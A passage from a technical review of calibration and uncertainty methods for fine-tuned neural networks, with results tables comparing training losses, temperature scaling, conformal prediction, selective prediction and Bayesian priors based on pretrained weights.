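| Early predictions only | 7.5% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Prototypes only | 7.8% | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| Both, with a late anchor | 9.7% | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Both, with an early anchor | 3.6% | 1.7% | 2.2% |

On Qwen3 8B, the full method reduced ECE from 8.1% to 2.0% on ARC-Challenge, from 2.4% to 1.3% on ARC-Easy and from 3.6% to 1.6% on SciQ. Accuracy stayed within one point of ordinary fine-tuning on both models.

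The late anchor does worse because the model has by then fitted the training labels, so p_early is close to the label and the target is close to 1 again. In the language-model experiments, the anchor was either the pretrained model or a copy saved after 5 to 15 training steps. With an anchor this early, the method resembles the penalties that preserve pretrained features, except that it acts mainly on predictions.

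This works only if the early model can already do the task, so an image network with a new head needs some training first. For a pretrained image network, Xie and colleagues took their anchor after five passes over 45,000 training images. A network trained on only 329 photographs might memorise many labels before it made useful predictions. Their smallest training set had 1,119 examples. They also didn't compare EUA-Cal with temperature scaling on the language models, although both methods use validation data, which EUA-Cal needs to choose its anchor.

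### Mixup, focal loss and evidential losses

Mixup trains a model on blends of two examples. If a blend is 70% one example and 30% another, its label is 0.7 for the first class and 0.3 for the second. Text can't be averaged directly, so researchers usually blend a language model's internal representations instead.

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the true class. With γ = 2, the factor is 0.16 at p = 0.6 and 0.01 at p = 0.9, so raising an already high confidence reduces the loss very little. Unlike cross-entropy, focal loss isn't a proper loss. If a yes/no outcome has a true probability of 0.9, a forecast of about 0.69 minimizes the expected focal loss at γ = 2.

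Evidential losses replace softmax. The network produces a non-negative amount of evidence e_k for each class k, and the probability of that class is (e_k + 1)/S, where S is the total evidence plus the number of classes, K. With four classes and no evidence, every class gets 0.25. With 36 units for one class and none for the others, that class gets 37/40 = 0.925. Training penalises evidence for wrong classes, but McNamara (2026) notes in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* that it sets no limit on evidence for the correct one, so the model can still become overconfident. IB-EDL, introduced in *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* (Li, Rügamer and colleagues, 2025), adds a penalty on the information that the model uses to produce its evidence.

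Xie and colleagues tested all of these methods on fine-tuned models. In each cell below, the first number is the usual ECE in per cent, calculated with groups of equal width. The second is calculated with groups that contain equal numbers of predictions.

| Method | Llama 3, ARC-Challenge | Llama 3, SciQ | Qwen3, ARC-Challenge | Qwen3, ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.2 / 17.1 | 6.4 / 6.1 | 8.1 / 7.9 | 2.4 / 2.3 |
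| Label smoothing | 15.2 / 15.5 | 3.2 / 5.6 | 3.5 / 5.6 | 3.9 / 3.9 |
| Mixup | 10.5 / 10.9 | 5.8 / 5.8 | 4.4 / 4.9 | 1.3 / 1.8 |
| Focal loss | 13.0 / 12.9 | 4.5 / 4.8 | 3.3 / 3.6 | 1.2 / 1.0 |
| Evidential loss | 11.3 / 13.3 | 2.9 / 6.2 | 5.5 / 5.9 | 3.0 / 3.7 |
| IB-EDL | 4.0 / 10.0 | 2.3 / 5.9 | 8.3 / 11.0 | 3.9 / 4.7 |
| EUA-Cal | 3.6 / 4.2 | 2.2 / 2.6 | 2.0 / 2.7 | 1.3 / 1.1 |

By the usual ECE, IB-EDL is nearly as good as EUA-Cal on Llama 3, but on Qwen3 it is no better than ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge and worse on ARC-Easy. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (Akturk, Sahin and colleagues, 2026), which two of IB-EDL's designers co-wrote, compares IB-EDL with plain temperature scaling on the older Qwen2 7B. Temperature scaling had the lower ECE on five of six datasets, and it doesn't require a new training loss.

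### Too little confidence on easy questions

The second numbers in the table show miscalibration that the usual ECE misses. On SciQ, label smoothing halves Llama 3's ECE with groups of equal width, but barely changes it with groups of equal size. Smoothing and evidential losses can push most confidences into a narrow range, so that a single equal-width group contains both easy and hard questions. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.97 on 50 easy questions and gets all of them right, and 0.96 on 50 harder ones and gets 46 right. If all 100 questions fall in one group, the average confidence is 0.965 and the accuracy is 0.96, a gap of only 0.005, even though the model is underconfident by 0.03 on the easy questions and overconfident by 0.04 on the harder ones.

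On ARC-Easy, the harm appears in both measures. Qwen3 gets about 97% of these questions right, so its ordinary confidence is nearly justified. Smoothing and both evidential losses made its calibration worse, while mixup, focal loss and EUA-Cal improved it. This is evidence against capping confidence at a fixed level more than against limiting confidence in general.

*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) found that smoothing can also worsen the ranking of answers by confidence. The paper's explanation is based on the gradients. With four classes, smoothing of 0.1 changes each training example's downward push on the top logit by +0.075 if the top answer matches the label and by −0.025 if it doesn't. The average extra push is therefore 0.1 × (the chance of being right) − 0.025. This is 0.07 for an answer that is right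 95% of the time and 0.025 for one that is right half the time, so smoothing lowers confidence most in the answers that are most likely to be right.

Xia and colleagues trained image networks on ImageNet with several amounts of smoothing. To keep the error rate among accepted predictions to 1%, every smoothed network had to reject nearly all the images. They trained these networks from scratch, so the size of the effect after fine-tuning is uncertain.

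### When the data change

None of these methods uses data from the setting where the model will be deployed. Label smoothing, for example, sets the same ceiling on confidence whether accuracy later turns out to be 92% or 72%. To test how this affects calibration on new data, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on ARC-Easy and measured its ECE on three other question sets.

| Method | ARC-Challenge | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
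|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.3% | 6.7% | 25.4% |
| Label smoothing | 18.7% | 5.0% | 21.8% |
| Mixup | 17.9% | 6.1% | 23.8% |
| Focal loss | 16.3% | 5.5% | 19.5% |
| Evidential loss | 13.3% | 2.3% | 18.4% |
| IB-EDL | 11.1% | 3.2% | 16.1% |
| EUA-Cal | 9.3% | 2.5% | 12.5% |

EUA-Cal cut ECE on CommonsenseQA by about half, but it was still more than seven times the 1.7% on ARC-Easy. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA was only about 73%, and confidence didn't fall far enough to match. The shift is also mild, since all four datasets consist of short multiple-choice questions.

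Evidential losses are also meant to help detect unfamiliar inputs, which should produce low total evidence. The usual measure is K/S, where K is the number of answer options and S is the total evidence plus K, so it equals 1 when there is no evidence. McNamara tried to reproduce the strong results reported for IB-EDL and found that the released code set K to four for questions from the training task but five for the unfamiliar ARC questions, nearly all of which have four options. Counting an extra option raises K/S even if the model is no less certain. With K set to four throughout, the AUC for distinguishing ARC-Easy questions from the training task fell from 0.96 to 0.60, not far above chance. Mathematics questions, which differ more from the training task, were easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.87.

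For image networks, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* covers more realistic changes, such as new scanners and different hospitals. Among networks fine-tuned from pretrained models, combining label smoothing with a penalty on low-entropy predictions gave the best-calibrated uncorrected probabilities on shifted data in six of eight datasets, but it often worsened calibration on unshifted data. Once the researchers corrected the probabilities with held-out data, no special training loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy.

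## Correcting a fine-tuned model with held-out data

A user who doesn't want to change the training can correct the finished model instead. They set aside some labelled examples of the target task, run the fine-tuned model on them, and use the results to adjust its output without changing its weights. Some corrections change the probabilities, while others replace the single answer with a set of possible answers or withhold the answer when confidence is low.

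### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 moves them further apart. Neither changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. The user chooses the T with the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the held-out examples, which takes a fraction of a second.

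The overconfident yes/no classifier described earlier has a margin of 5, a confidence of 0.993 and an accuracy of 75%. Its NLL on new cases is lowest at a margin of 1.10, so the best temperature is 5/1.10 = 4.55. Dividing the margin by this temperature lowers the classifier's confidence to 0.75, matching its accuracy, and reduces the NLL from 1.26 to 0.56 without changing any answers.

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling on two networks that they had pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to recognise 200 bird species and 196 car models. ECE fell from 9.2% to 1.9% on birds, using 2,897 held-out images, and from 4.3% to 2.4% on cars, using 4,020. They also tried matrix scaling, which applies a full linear transformation to the logits. With 200 classes, it has 40,200 parameters, far too many to fit with 2,897 images, and it raised the ECE on birds to 21.1%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026)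 prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the predicted class.

The temperature T is a single number, so it is hard to overfit, but fitting it can still fail when the held-out set is very small. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model makes no errors on the held-out examples, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes the probability of each predicted class to 1. A model with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of getting all of 20 held-out examples right. One remedy they mention is to forbid temperatures below 1.

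That remedy assumes the model is overconfident to begin with. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, fine-tuned a small text model on eight examples per class to sort requests to a digital assistant into eight types. It was right more than 90% of the time, but its confidence lay between 0.15 and 0.65, for an ECE of 51.5%. Temperature scaling brought this down to 4.0%, which required making the logits larger. (Basu reports a temperature of 10, which makes sense only as a multiplier.)

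Even when the model makes some errors on the held-out set, the fitted temperature is noisy. In the yes/no example, it sets confidence equal to held-out accuracy. With 50 held-out examples, that accuracy has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so a corrected confidence of 0.69 or 0.81 would not be unusual.

The main limitation, which more held-out data doesn't remove, is that the corrected probabilities depend only on the logits. Suppose a clinic has two cameras, and the model is right on 75% of photographs from the first and 55% from the second, with the same logit margin of 5 on every photograph. A temperature fitted on the first camera's photographs gives every photograph a confidence of 0.75. One fitted on an equal mix gives 0.65, which is correct on average but wrong by 10 points for each camera. No temperature can give different confidences to two inputs with the same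 logits, even if the features of one are far from anything in the training data.

In a yes/no task, temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of cases by confidence unchanged. A clinic that sends the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence to an expert would send the same cases as before scaling.

Several research groups have replaced the fixed temperature with one that a small network computes for each input. Training this network takes more held-out data than fitting a single temperature, and the data must include some unusual inputs. Bayesian methods try to solve the same problem without such examples, by checking whether different plausible weight settings give different predictions.

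### Classes missing from the target data

Temperature scaling also can't repair a model whose logits are too low for some classes but not others. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) studies one way this happens. A user takes a classifier that recognises many classes, fine-tunes it on new data that contain only some of them, and later needs the rest.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers on sketches, paintings and cartoons of half the classes. Accuracy on new pictures of those classes rose from 23.5% to 81.3%, but accuracy on the classes left out of fine-tuning fell from 23.8% to 3.5%.

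The features for the absent classes had improved, even though the result looks like forgetting. Mai and colleagues ignored the head and assigned each picture to the class with the nearest average feature vector. By this test, accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% to 50.5%. The head could also still tell the absent classes apart when they restricted its choice to those classes.

The logits of the absent classes had become too low. No training picture belongs to these classes, so training pushes all their logits down. The weights for these classes moved in nearly the same direction, so their logits fell together and mostly kept their order.

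The repair adds a constant γ to the logit of every class absent from the fine-tuning data. Suppose a sketch of a truck gets a logit of 6 for "truck", 4 for "bus" and 8 for "dog", and only "dog" was in the fine-tuning data. With γ = 3, the logits become 9, 7 and 8, and the model predicts "truck". Dividing the original logits by a temperature would leave the logit for "dog" the highest.

Choosing γ is difficult without labelled examples of the absent classes. Mai and colleagues tried two methods. The first uses the average gap between the logits of absent classes and those of fine-tuning classes other than the correct one. The second splits the fine-tuning classes into two groups, treats one as absent, and looks for the γ that balances accuracy between them. The table lists accuracy on the fine-tuning classes first, then on the absent classes. VTAB here is a group of eight varied image tasks,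 and Office-Home has 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles.

| Model | ImageNet variants | VTAB | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 23.5% / 23.8% | 59.3% / 57.4% | 61.8% / 65.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3% / 3.5% | 86.4% / 39.1% | 88.3% / 22.4% |
| γ from the logit gap | 80.3% / 30.5% | 85.3% / 48.2% | 87.7% / 44.9% |
| γ from split classes | 60.1% / 54.0% | 47.1% / 67.8% | 82.3% / 63.1% |
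| Best γ, chosen on test data | 73.6% / 47.6% | 75.6% / 62.8% | 79.1% / 66.9% |

The logit gap correction is safe but fixes only part of the problem. Splitting the classes recovers more on the absent ones, but it overcorrects on VTAB, where accuracy over all classes drops from 62.8% to 57.4%. The last row uses test labels, so it shows only what a perfect choice could achieve.

The benefit was robust with plain gradient descent, but with Adam it required a small learning rate. It was also smaller when the fine-tuning classes were similar to each other, such as breeds of dog. "Calibrated" in the paper's title refers to the relative level of the logits. The experiments measure accuracy, not whether predictions made with 0.8 confidence are right 80% of the time.

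### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's scores into prediction sets with guaranteed coverage. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows in the account by Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*:

1. Fine-tune the model without the n held-out examples, then freeze it.
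2. Give each held-out example a score, for instance 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the true class.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate α. Round (n + 1)(1 − α) up to a whole number k, and take the k-th smallest score as the threshold.
4. For a new input, calculate the score that each class would have if it were the true one. The prediction set contains every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

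With 50 held-out examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the 46th smallest score, because 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46. If that score is 0.85, each set contains all grades with a probability of at least 0.15. For the retinal photograph with probabilities of 0.62 for "moderate", 0.23 for "severe" and less than 0.1 for every other grade, the set is {moderate, severe}.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out examples and the new one is equally likely. This is true if they are independent draws from the same population. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 51, so it is among the 46 smallest with probability 46/51 = 0.902. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or its probabilities are miscalibrated. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α, and if there are no ties it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n +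 1).

A poor model's prediction sets are still valid, but they are large. The yes/no classifier with a margin of 5 has a score of 0.007 when it is right and 0.993 when it is wrong. Since it is wrong on a quarter of cases, the 46th smallest of 50 scores is almost certainly 0.993, and every prediction set is {yes, no}. Temperature scaling changes the two scores to 0.25 and 0.75 but leaves the sets the same. In a yes/no task, a temperature never changes the order of these scores, so it can't change the sets. With more classes, it can change the sets but doesn't always improve them.

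The 0.902 is an average over possible held-out sets, and a clinic has only one. With 50 examples, a threshold's coverage on future patients follows a Beta(46, 5) distribution, with a mean of 0.902 and a standard deviation of about 0.04. The clinic has a 43% chance of getting coverage below 90% and an 11% chance of getting coverage below 85%. With 1,000 examples, coverage has about a 96% chance of lying between 0.88 and 0.92, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024).

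Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, argue that users with small held-out sets need a guarantee for the one predictor they have. Based on the Beta distribution of coverage, a clinic with 50 held-out examples would have to use the 49th smallest score instead of the 46th to be 90% sure of at least 90% coverage. This would raise its average coverage to 96% and make its prediction sets larger.

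### Coverage for each kind of case

Coverage is also an average over inputs. If 90% of photographs are easy, and the sets cover the true grade for 95% of the easy photographs but only 45% of the hard ones, total coverage is still 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple score above tends to cover easy groups too often and hard groups too rarely.

An alternative score adds up the probabilities from the most likely class down to the true one. For the same photograph, the score is 0.62 if the true grade is "moderate" and 0.62 + 0.23 = 0.85 if it is "severe". The resulting sets usually spread coverage more evenly, although coverage is still guaranteed only on average.

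A guarantee for each grade requires a separate threshold, calculated only from held-out examples of that grade. A 90% target requires at least nine such examples, because with fewer than nine, k is larger than n and the grade has to go into every set. A 95% target requires at least 19. The retinal dataset has only 16 photographs of mild disease, so holding out nine for a 90% target would leave seven for training, and a 95% target would put "mild" in every set even if all 16 were held out.

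### Using the same labels twice

Using the same labels for both fine-tuning and calibration, as someone with very few labels may want to do, breaks exchangeability. Fine-tuning raises the probabilities of the training labels, so the scores on these examples are lower than on new ones, and the threshold comes out too low. In the extreme case, a head that fits all 329 retinal photographs with near-certainty has scores close to zero on all of them, and its prediction sets would leave out the true grade about as often as the model is wrong, or more often.

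Two studies from 2025 examine this problem in medical vision-language models, which can classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. Both use nine datasets of tissue samples, retinal photographs and chest X-rays, with up to 16 labelled images per class.

Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction*, started with models that were about 50% accurate without adaptation. Using all the labels for calibration gave 89.4% coverage for a 90% target, but the prediction sets contained four classes on average. When they trained a linear classifier on the same labels before calibrating, coverage fell below the target. They instead adapted the model to the calibration and test images together, using the labels in this step only to estimate how common each class is. Coverage was then 89.8%,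 the average set shrank to 3.3 classes, and accuracy rose by about 5 points.

*Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that uses the labels for training as well. For each new image and each possible class, the method adds the image to the labelled examples as if it belonged to that class, and refits the linear classifier. It includes the class in the prediction set if the new image's score is not unusually high among all the scores. When the method tries the true class, the classifier has trained on the new image in the same way as on the others, so exchangeability holds again. The sets were up to 27% smaller than those of the unadapted model. Adaptation itself raised accuracy by about 17 points on average.

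This method requires one refit per class for every new image. On a dataset with 16 classes, refitting with ordinary gradient training took at least 2.8 seconds per image. The researchers replaced the training with a formula that adds each class's labelled feature vectors to its text description, which took 0.03 seconds. Refitting a whole network for every class and image would be impractical.

### Recalibrating uncertainty for atomic energies

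Conformal prediction works for numerical outcomes too. If a model predicts f(x) and a second model estimates its typical error σ(x), the score is the actual error divided by σ(x). The threshold q then gives the interval f(x) ± qσ(x).

In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) applied this to interatomic potentials, which are networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. They froze two pretrained potentials and trained separate, much smaller models to estimate each potential's errors from its internal features. They pretrained these uncertainty models on between 1.5 million and more than 11 million structures, then fine-tuned them on two small datasets containing 2,651 and 987 binding energies of organic molecules on surfaces.

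Calibration error here is the absolute gap between the stated and actual coverage of intervals, averaged over every level from 0% to 100%. The worst possible value is 0.5. With no data from the new task, some uncertainty models had an average error above 0.35 across seven binding datasets. After fine-tuning and a conformal correction on the two small datasets, nearly all were below 0.1.

The conformal step accounts for most of this improvement, since uncertainty models trained from scratch on the small datasets were about as well calibrated after the same correction. Pretraining instead helped the models rank predictions by their likely error. The pretrained and fine-tuned models ranked significantly better than the models trained from scratch in 5 of 12 comparisons and significantly worse in none. The conformal step can't affect this ranking, because multiplying every σ(x) by the same q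 leaves their order unchanged.

### Answering only when confident

A prediction set is of little use to a system that has to act on a single answer. In selective prediction, the model returns its top answer when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person or a stronger model. In work on selective prediction, "coverage" means the share of queries that the model answers.

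Basu compares ways to choose the threshold with a guarantee. The main comparison requires 90% confidence that no more than 10% of all queries are both answered and wrong. The user counts these errors in the held-out data at each candidate threshold and calculates an upper bound on their true rate. Testing 100 thresholds normally requires a correction, because each test is another chance to accept a bad threshold by luck. But the error rate can only rise as the threshold falls, so the user can avoid the correction by starting at the strictest threshold, moving down and stopping at the first one whose bound exceeds 10%.

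The table shows the share of test queries answered. The model is wrong about 9% of the time on MASSIVE, the eight-class task described earlier, and about 44% of the time on NyayaBench, which has 20 classes.

| Upper bound | MASSIVE, 549 held out | NyayaBench, 134 held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, allowing for 100 thresholds | 73.8% | none |
| Hoeffding, tested in order | 94.0% | 3.4% |
| Exact binomial, tested in order | 100.0% | 18.5% |
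| Betting, tested in order | 96.0% | 18.5% |
| Betting with transfer from MASSIVE | not applicable | 18.5% |

Hoeffding's inequality adds the same margin whatever the observed error rate. With 134 examples, this margin is 9.3 percentage points, so even one error in the held-out data pushes the bound above the 10% limit. The exact binomial bound allows up to eight errors because it accounts for the lower variance when errors are rare. The betting bound also adapts to the observed errors.

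Two of the methods without transfer also reach the 18.5% that Basu attributes in the abstract to a new transfer method, which starts the betting bound from error rates on the larger dataset. With a stricter limit of 5%, transfer raised the share of queries answered from 5.5% to 6.9%, or two more of the 146 test queries. For someone with few labels, the choice of bound matters much more than transfer.

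The guarantee is also limited because it allows wrong answers on up to 10% of all queries, rather than 10% of those the model answers. If the model answers 18.5% of queries, more than half of those answers could be wrong without violating the guarantee. A user who needs most of the answers to be right has to bound the error rate among the answered queries, which is harder because there are fewer of them.

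### What held-out examples cost

Every example held out for a correction is one fewer for fine-tuning. For the retinal dataset, holding out 50 photographs removes 15% of the training data. In the WinoGrande experiments, each doubling of a training set of about this size raised accuracy by roughly two points. At that rate, losing 15% would lower accuracy by about half a point. That loss is small compared with the 20-point calibration error the correction removes, but a random 15% would include only two or three of the 16 mild cases, too few to show how well the model does on mild disease.

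Cross-validation wastes less data by holding out each example in turn, but it requires fine-tuning several models, and the conformal guarantee is usually weaker. *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) adds unlabelled examples to a small calibration set to make coverage more stable. *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025) covers the case where data protection rules leave the user with a trained model but no labels. Without labels, any such method needs an assumption about how the model's errors behave that the standard guarantee doesn't require.

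### When new data differ from the held-out data

All of these corrections assume that future inputs resemble the held-out ones. If the yes/no classifier's accuracy falls from 75% to 60% at a new hospital while its margins stay at 5, a temperature of 4.55 still gives a confidence of 0.75. Conformal sets fail similarly. The threshold stays fixed while the true classes get lower probabilities, so coverage drops without any warning in the output.

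Even a modest change can cause such failures. In the medical studies, even plain split conformal prediction missed its coverage target on some datasets. Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues point out that the test images come from new patients, and that the usual practice of collecting equal numbers of each class doesn't match how common the classes are in the clinic. If patients contribute several photographs each, holding out whole patients gives a more realistic estimate than holding out single photographs.

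Users can build in a safety margin if they specify how large a shift they expect. One bound that Basu tests allows for a rise of one percentage point in the rate of wrong answers after calibration. On MASSIVE, this margin reduced the share of queries answered from 73.8% to 62.7%.

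## Using the pretrained weights as a Bayesian prior

Ordinary fine-tuning uses the pretrained weights only as a starting point. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Pre-Train Your Loss* that a good optimiser should reach the same solution from any starting point, unless several solutions fit the training data equally well. A Bayesian prior based on the pretrained weights keeps pulling the solution towards them however long training runs.

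### Penalising distance from the pretrained weights

The simplest such prior is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the pretrained weights w₀, with the same variance σ² for every weight. Minus the logarithm of the posterior is then, up to a constant,

Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) + ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²)

The weights at the peak of the posterior minimise the cross-entropy summed over the target dataset plus a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. He and colleagues tested this penalty as a way to preserve features. The summed cross-entropy grows with the number of examples but the penalty doesn't, so the prior matters most for small datasets. A new head has no pretrained values, so it usually gets a prior centred on zero.

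*On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials* (2025) uses this kind of prior for networks that predict the energies of atoms. It assumes that the pretrained weights need a small, unknown change to suit the new material.

The posterior's peak is still a point estimate, and the uncertainty comes from the rest of the distribution. For example, a weight might have a pretrained value of 0, while the target data alone would put it at 3 with a precision (one divided by the variance) of 1. If the prior and likelihood are Gaussian, their precisions add, and the posterior mean is the average of their means, weighted by precision. A prior variance of 0.1 means a prior precision of 10, so the posterior has a precision of 11, a mean of 3/11 ≈ 0.27 and a standard deviation of 1/√11 ≈ 0.30.

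| Prior variance | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | −0.3 to 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.6 to 4.2 |
| No prior | 3 | 1.0 to 5.0 |

If the right value for the target task is 3, the narrow prior pulls the estimate away from 3 and also shrinks the interval. Over repeated target datasets, this 95% interval would almost never contain 3, while the wider prior's interval would contain it about 92% of the time. A prior that is too narrow around the pretrained weights therefore causes overconfidence.

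If the right value is 0.2, the narrow prior gives an interval that nearly always contains it and is less than a third as wide as the one without a prior. The right prior variance depends on how far the weights need to move, and a small target dataset contains little information about that.

### Learning the prior's shape from pretraining

A single variance treats all weights alike, although a network can tolerate large changes in some directions and hardly any in others. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues estimate these directions from the pretraining task:

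1. They continue pretraining for a while and record the weights along the way. The average of these weights becomes the prior's mean, and their spread becomes its covariance. A full covariance matrix would be far too large to store, so they keep each weight's own variance and a few directions in which many weights vary together.
2. They multiply the covariance by a factor λ of at least 1, which widens the prior.
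3. They replace the head, then either find the peak of the posterior on the target data or draw samples from it. The sampler adds noise to gradient training, so that the weights wander through the posterior instead of settling at one point.

The fitted distribution has to be widened because it gets narrower with more pretraining data, but being certain about the best weights for pretraining doesn't make them right for the target task. On CIFAR-10, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that setting λ too small hurt accuracy much more than setting it too large, just as the narrow prior does more damage in the one-weight example.

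They tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, 102 kinds of flower and 37 breeds of pet, using 5 to 50,000 training images. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels. The table gives its CIFAR-10 error rates in per cent.

| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.6 | 61.0 | 36.8 | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| Ten fine-tuned networks, averaged | 81.3 | 57.0 | 32.3 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
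| Learned prior, peak only | 75.9 | 49.3 | 26.8 | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| Learned prior, ten samples | 73.8 | 43.1 | 21.6 | 7.8 | 4.0 |

With 1,000 training images, sampling with the learned prior cut the error from 8.7% to 7.8% on flowers and from 25.0% to 21.4% on pets. The gains were smaller for segmentation, where the network labels every pixel. On the PASCAL VOC dataset, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 73.2% to 74.2%.

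Sampling with the learned prior also gave the best NLL and calibration. On CIFAR-10, even Bayesian networks with a prior centred on zero had a better NLL than ordinary fine-tuning, although they made more errors, so the fine-tuned networks must have been badly miscalibrated. Learning the prior takes about as much computation as 30 passes over the pretraining data, but this only has to be done once. Sampling then takes about five times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and each prediction takes ten times as much.

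### A retest with better tuning

Much of the gain in accuracy seems to come from a weak baseline. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes repeated the comparison in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors* (2024) with the same architecture and pretrained weights, but tuned every method separately for each dataset and training set size. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, ordinary fine-tuning had an error of 18% to 22%, compared with 36.8% in the table, which makes it about as accurate as the ten samples from the learned prior.

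Across five datasets with 5 to 300 examples per class, priors centred on the pretrained weights gave negligible or negative accuracy gains on two, gains of 1.5 to 3 points on two others, and a gain of more than 8 points on the fifth. Harvey and colleagues also found that the original code mistakenly applied the widening factor twice to the shared directions, so λ = 10 increased the variance in those directions a hundredfold. In their corrected comparison, a prior with one variance for all weights was competitive with the learned covariance.

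Harvey and colleagues compared only the peaks of the posteriors, and mainly by accuracy. Their results therefore don't settle whether sampling improves calibration.

### A prior on the data

A prior centred on the pretrained weights can hold the network back when the target task differs a lot from pretraining. Lee, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transfer Learning with Flexible Nonparametric Posterior Sampling*, avoid this by placing the prior on the distribution of the target data instead of on the weights. Their method, nonparametric transfer learning, works as follows:

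1. Train a linear probe on the target dataset and record its prediction for each training image. Pairing the images with these predictions gives a second, artificial dataset that reflects what the pretrained features suggest.
2. Draw a random importance for every real and artificial example from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers with a fixed sum.
3. Fine-tune the network, starting from the linear probe, with each example's loss multiplied by its importance.
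4. Repeat with new random numbers. Each fitted network is one sample from the posterior.

A number α sets the strength of the prior. On average, the artificial examples receive α/(α + n) of the total importance, where n is the number of real examples. With 329 retinal photographs and α = 110, that share is about a quarter. Lee and colleagues choose the α that gives the lowest NLL on a held-out tenth of the training data. With α = 0, the method would be a Bayesian version of the bootstrap.

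The random importances show which conclusions depend on few examples. With a small α, the 16 photographs of mild disease might together count as much as 9 ordinary photographs in one draw and 24 in another, so the fitted networks would tend to disagree more about mild disease than about the common grades.

Lee and colleagues compared this with priors centred on the pretrained weights. The table shows averages for a ResNet-50 over five datasets of birds, everyday objects, textures, flowers and pets. "One variance" is the simple Gaussian prior, and "learned covariance" is the prior of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues.

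| Method | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned network | 83.1% | 0.739 |
| 30 posterior samples, one variance | 84.0% | 0.614 |
| 30 posterior samples, learned covariance | 84.0% | 0.615 |
| Ten fitted networks, one variance | 85.0% | 0.595 |
| Ten fitted networks, learned covariance | 84.9% | 0.594 |
| Nonparametric transfer learning | 85.4% | 0.554 |

The learned covariance made no difference here, which extends the finding of Harvey and colleagues to averaged predictions. With a smaller network on four other datasets, it slightly improved the average NLL of the posterior samples, from 0.915 to 0.900, but worsened that of the fitted networks, from 0.853 to 0.899.

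Nonparametric transfer learning also did better on text and on corrupted images. On three language tasks with about 2,500 to 8,600 training examples, its average NLL was 0.371, compared with 0.411 for an ensemble with the simple prior. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar defects, its NLL was 0.698, compared with 0.847 for the next best method. It was also more accurate on these images (79.3% versus 76.3% for the runner-up), so better calibration accounts for only part of the difference in NLL.

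Running ten networks for each prediction takes ten times the compute of running one. Lee and colleagues also averaged the weights of their samples into a single network, choosing which samples to include. The averaged network had an NLL of 0.603 on the five image datasets, much better than one ordinary fine-tuned network, which uses the same compute per prediction.

The artificial dataset could add little when there are very few real examples. Without a penalty or early stopping, a linear probe can fit all 329 retinal grades exactly. Its predictions would then repeat the real labels, so no value of α would add information from pretraining.

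### A prior that favours uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

A prior that keeps the weights near their pretrained values doesn't guarantee that the model will be unsure about an image unlike anything in the target dataset. In *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*, Rudner, Pan and colleagues (2025) use a prior that favours weights that give uncertain predictions on a set of unfamiliar inputs. The user supplies these inputs, which are called context inputs.

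Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026), in *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, give the full derivation and apply it in intensive care. The prior has the form

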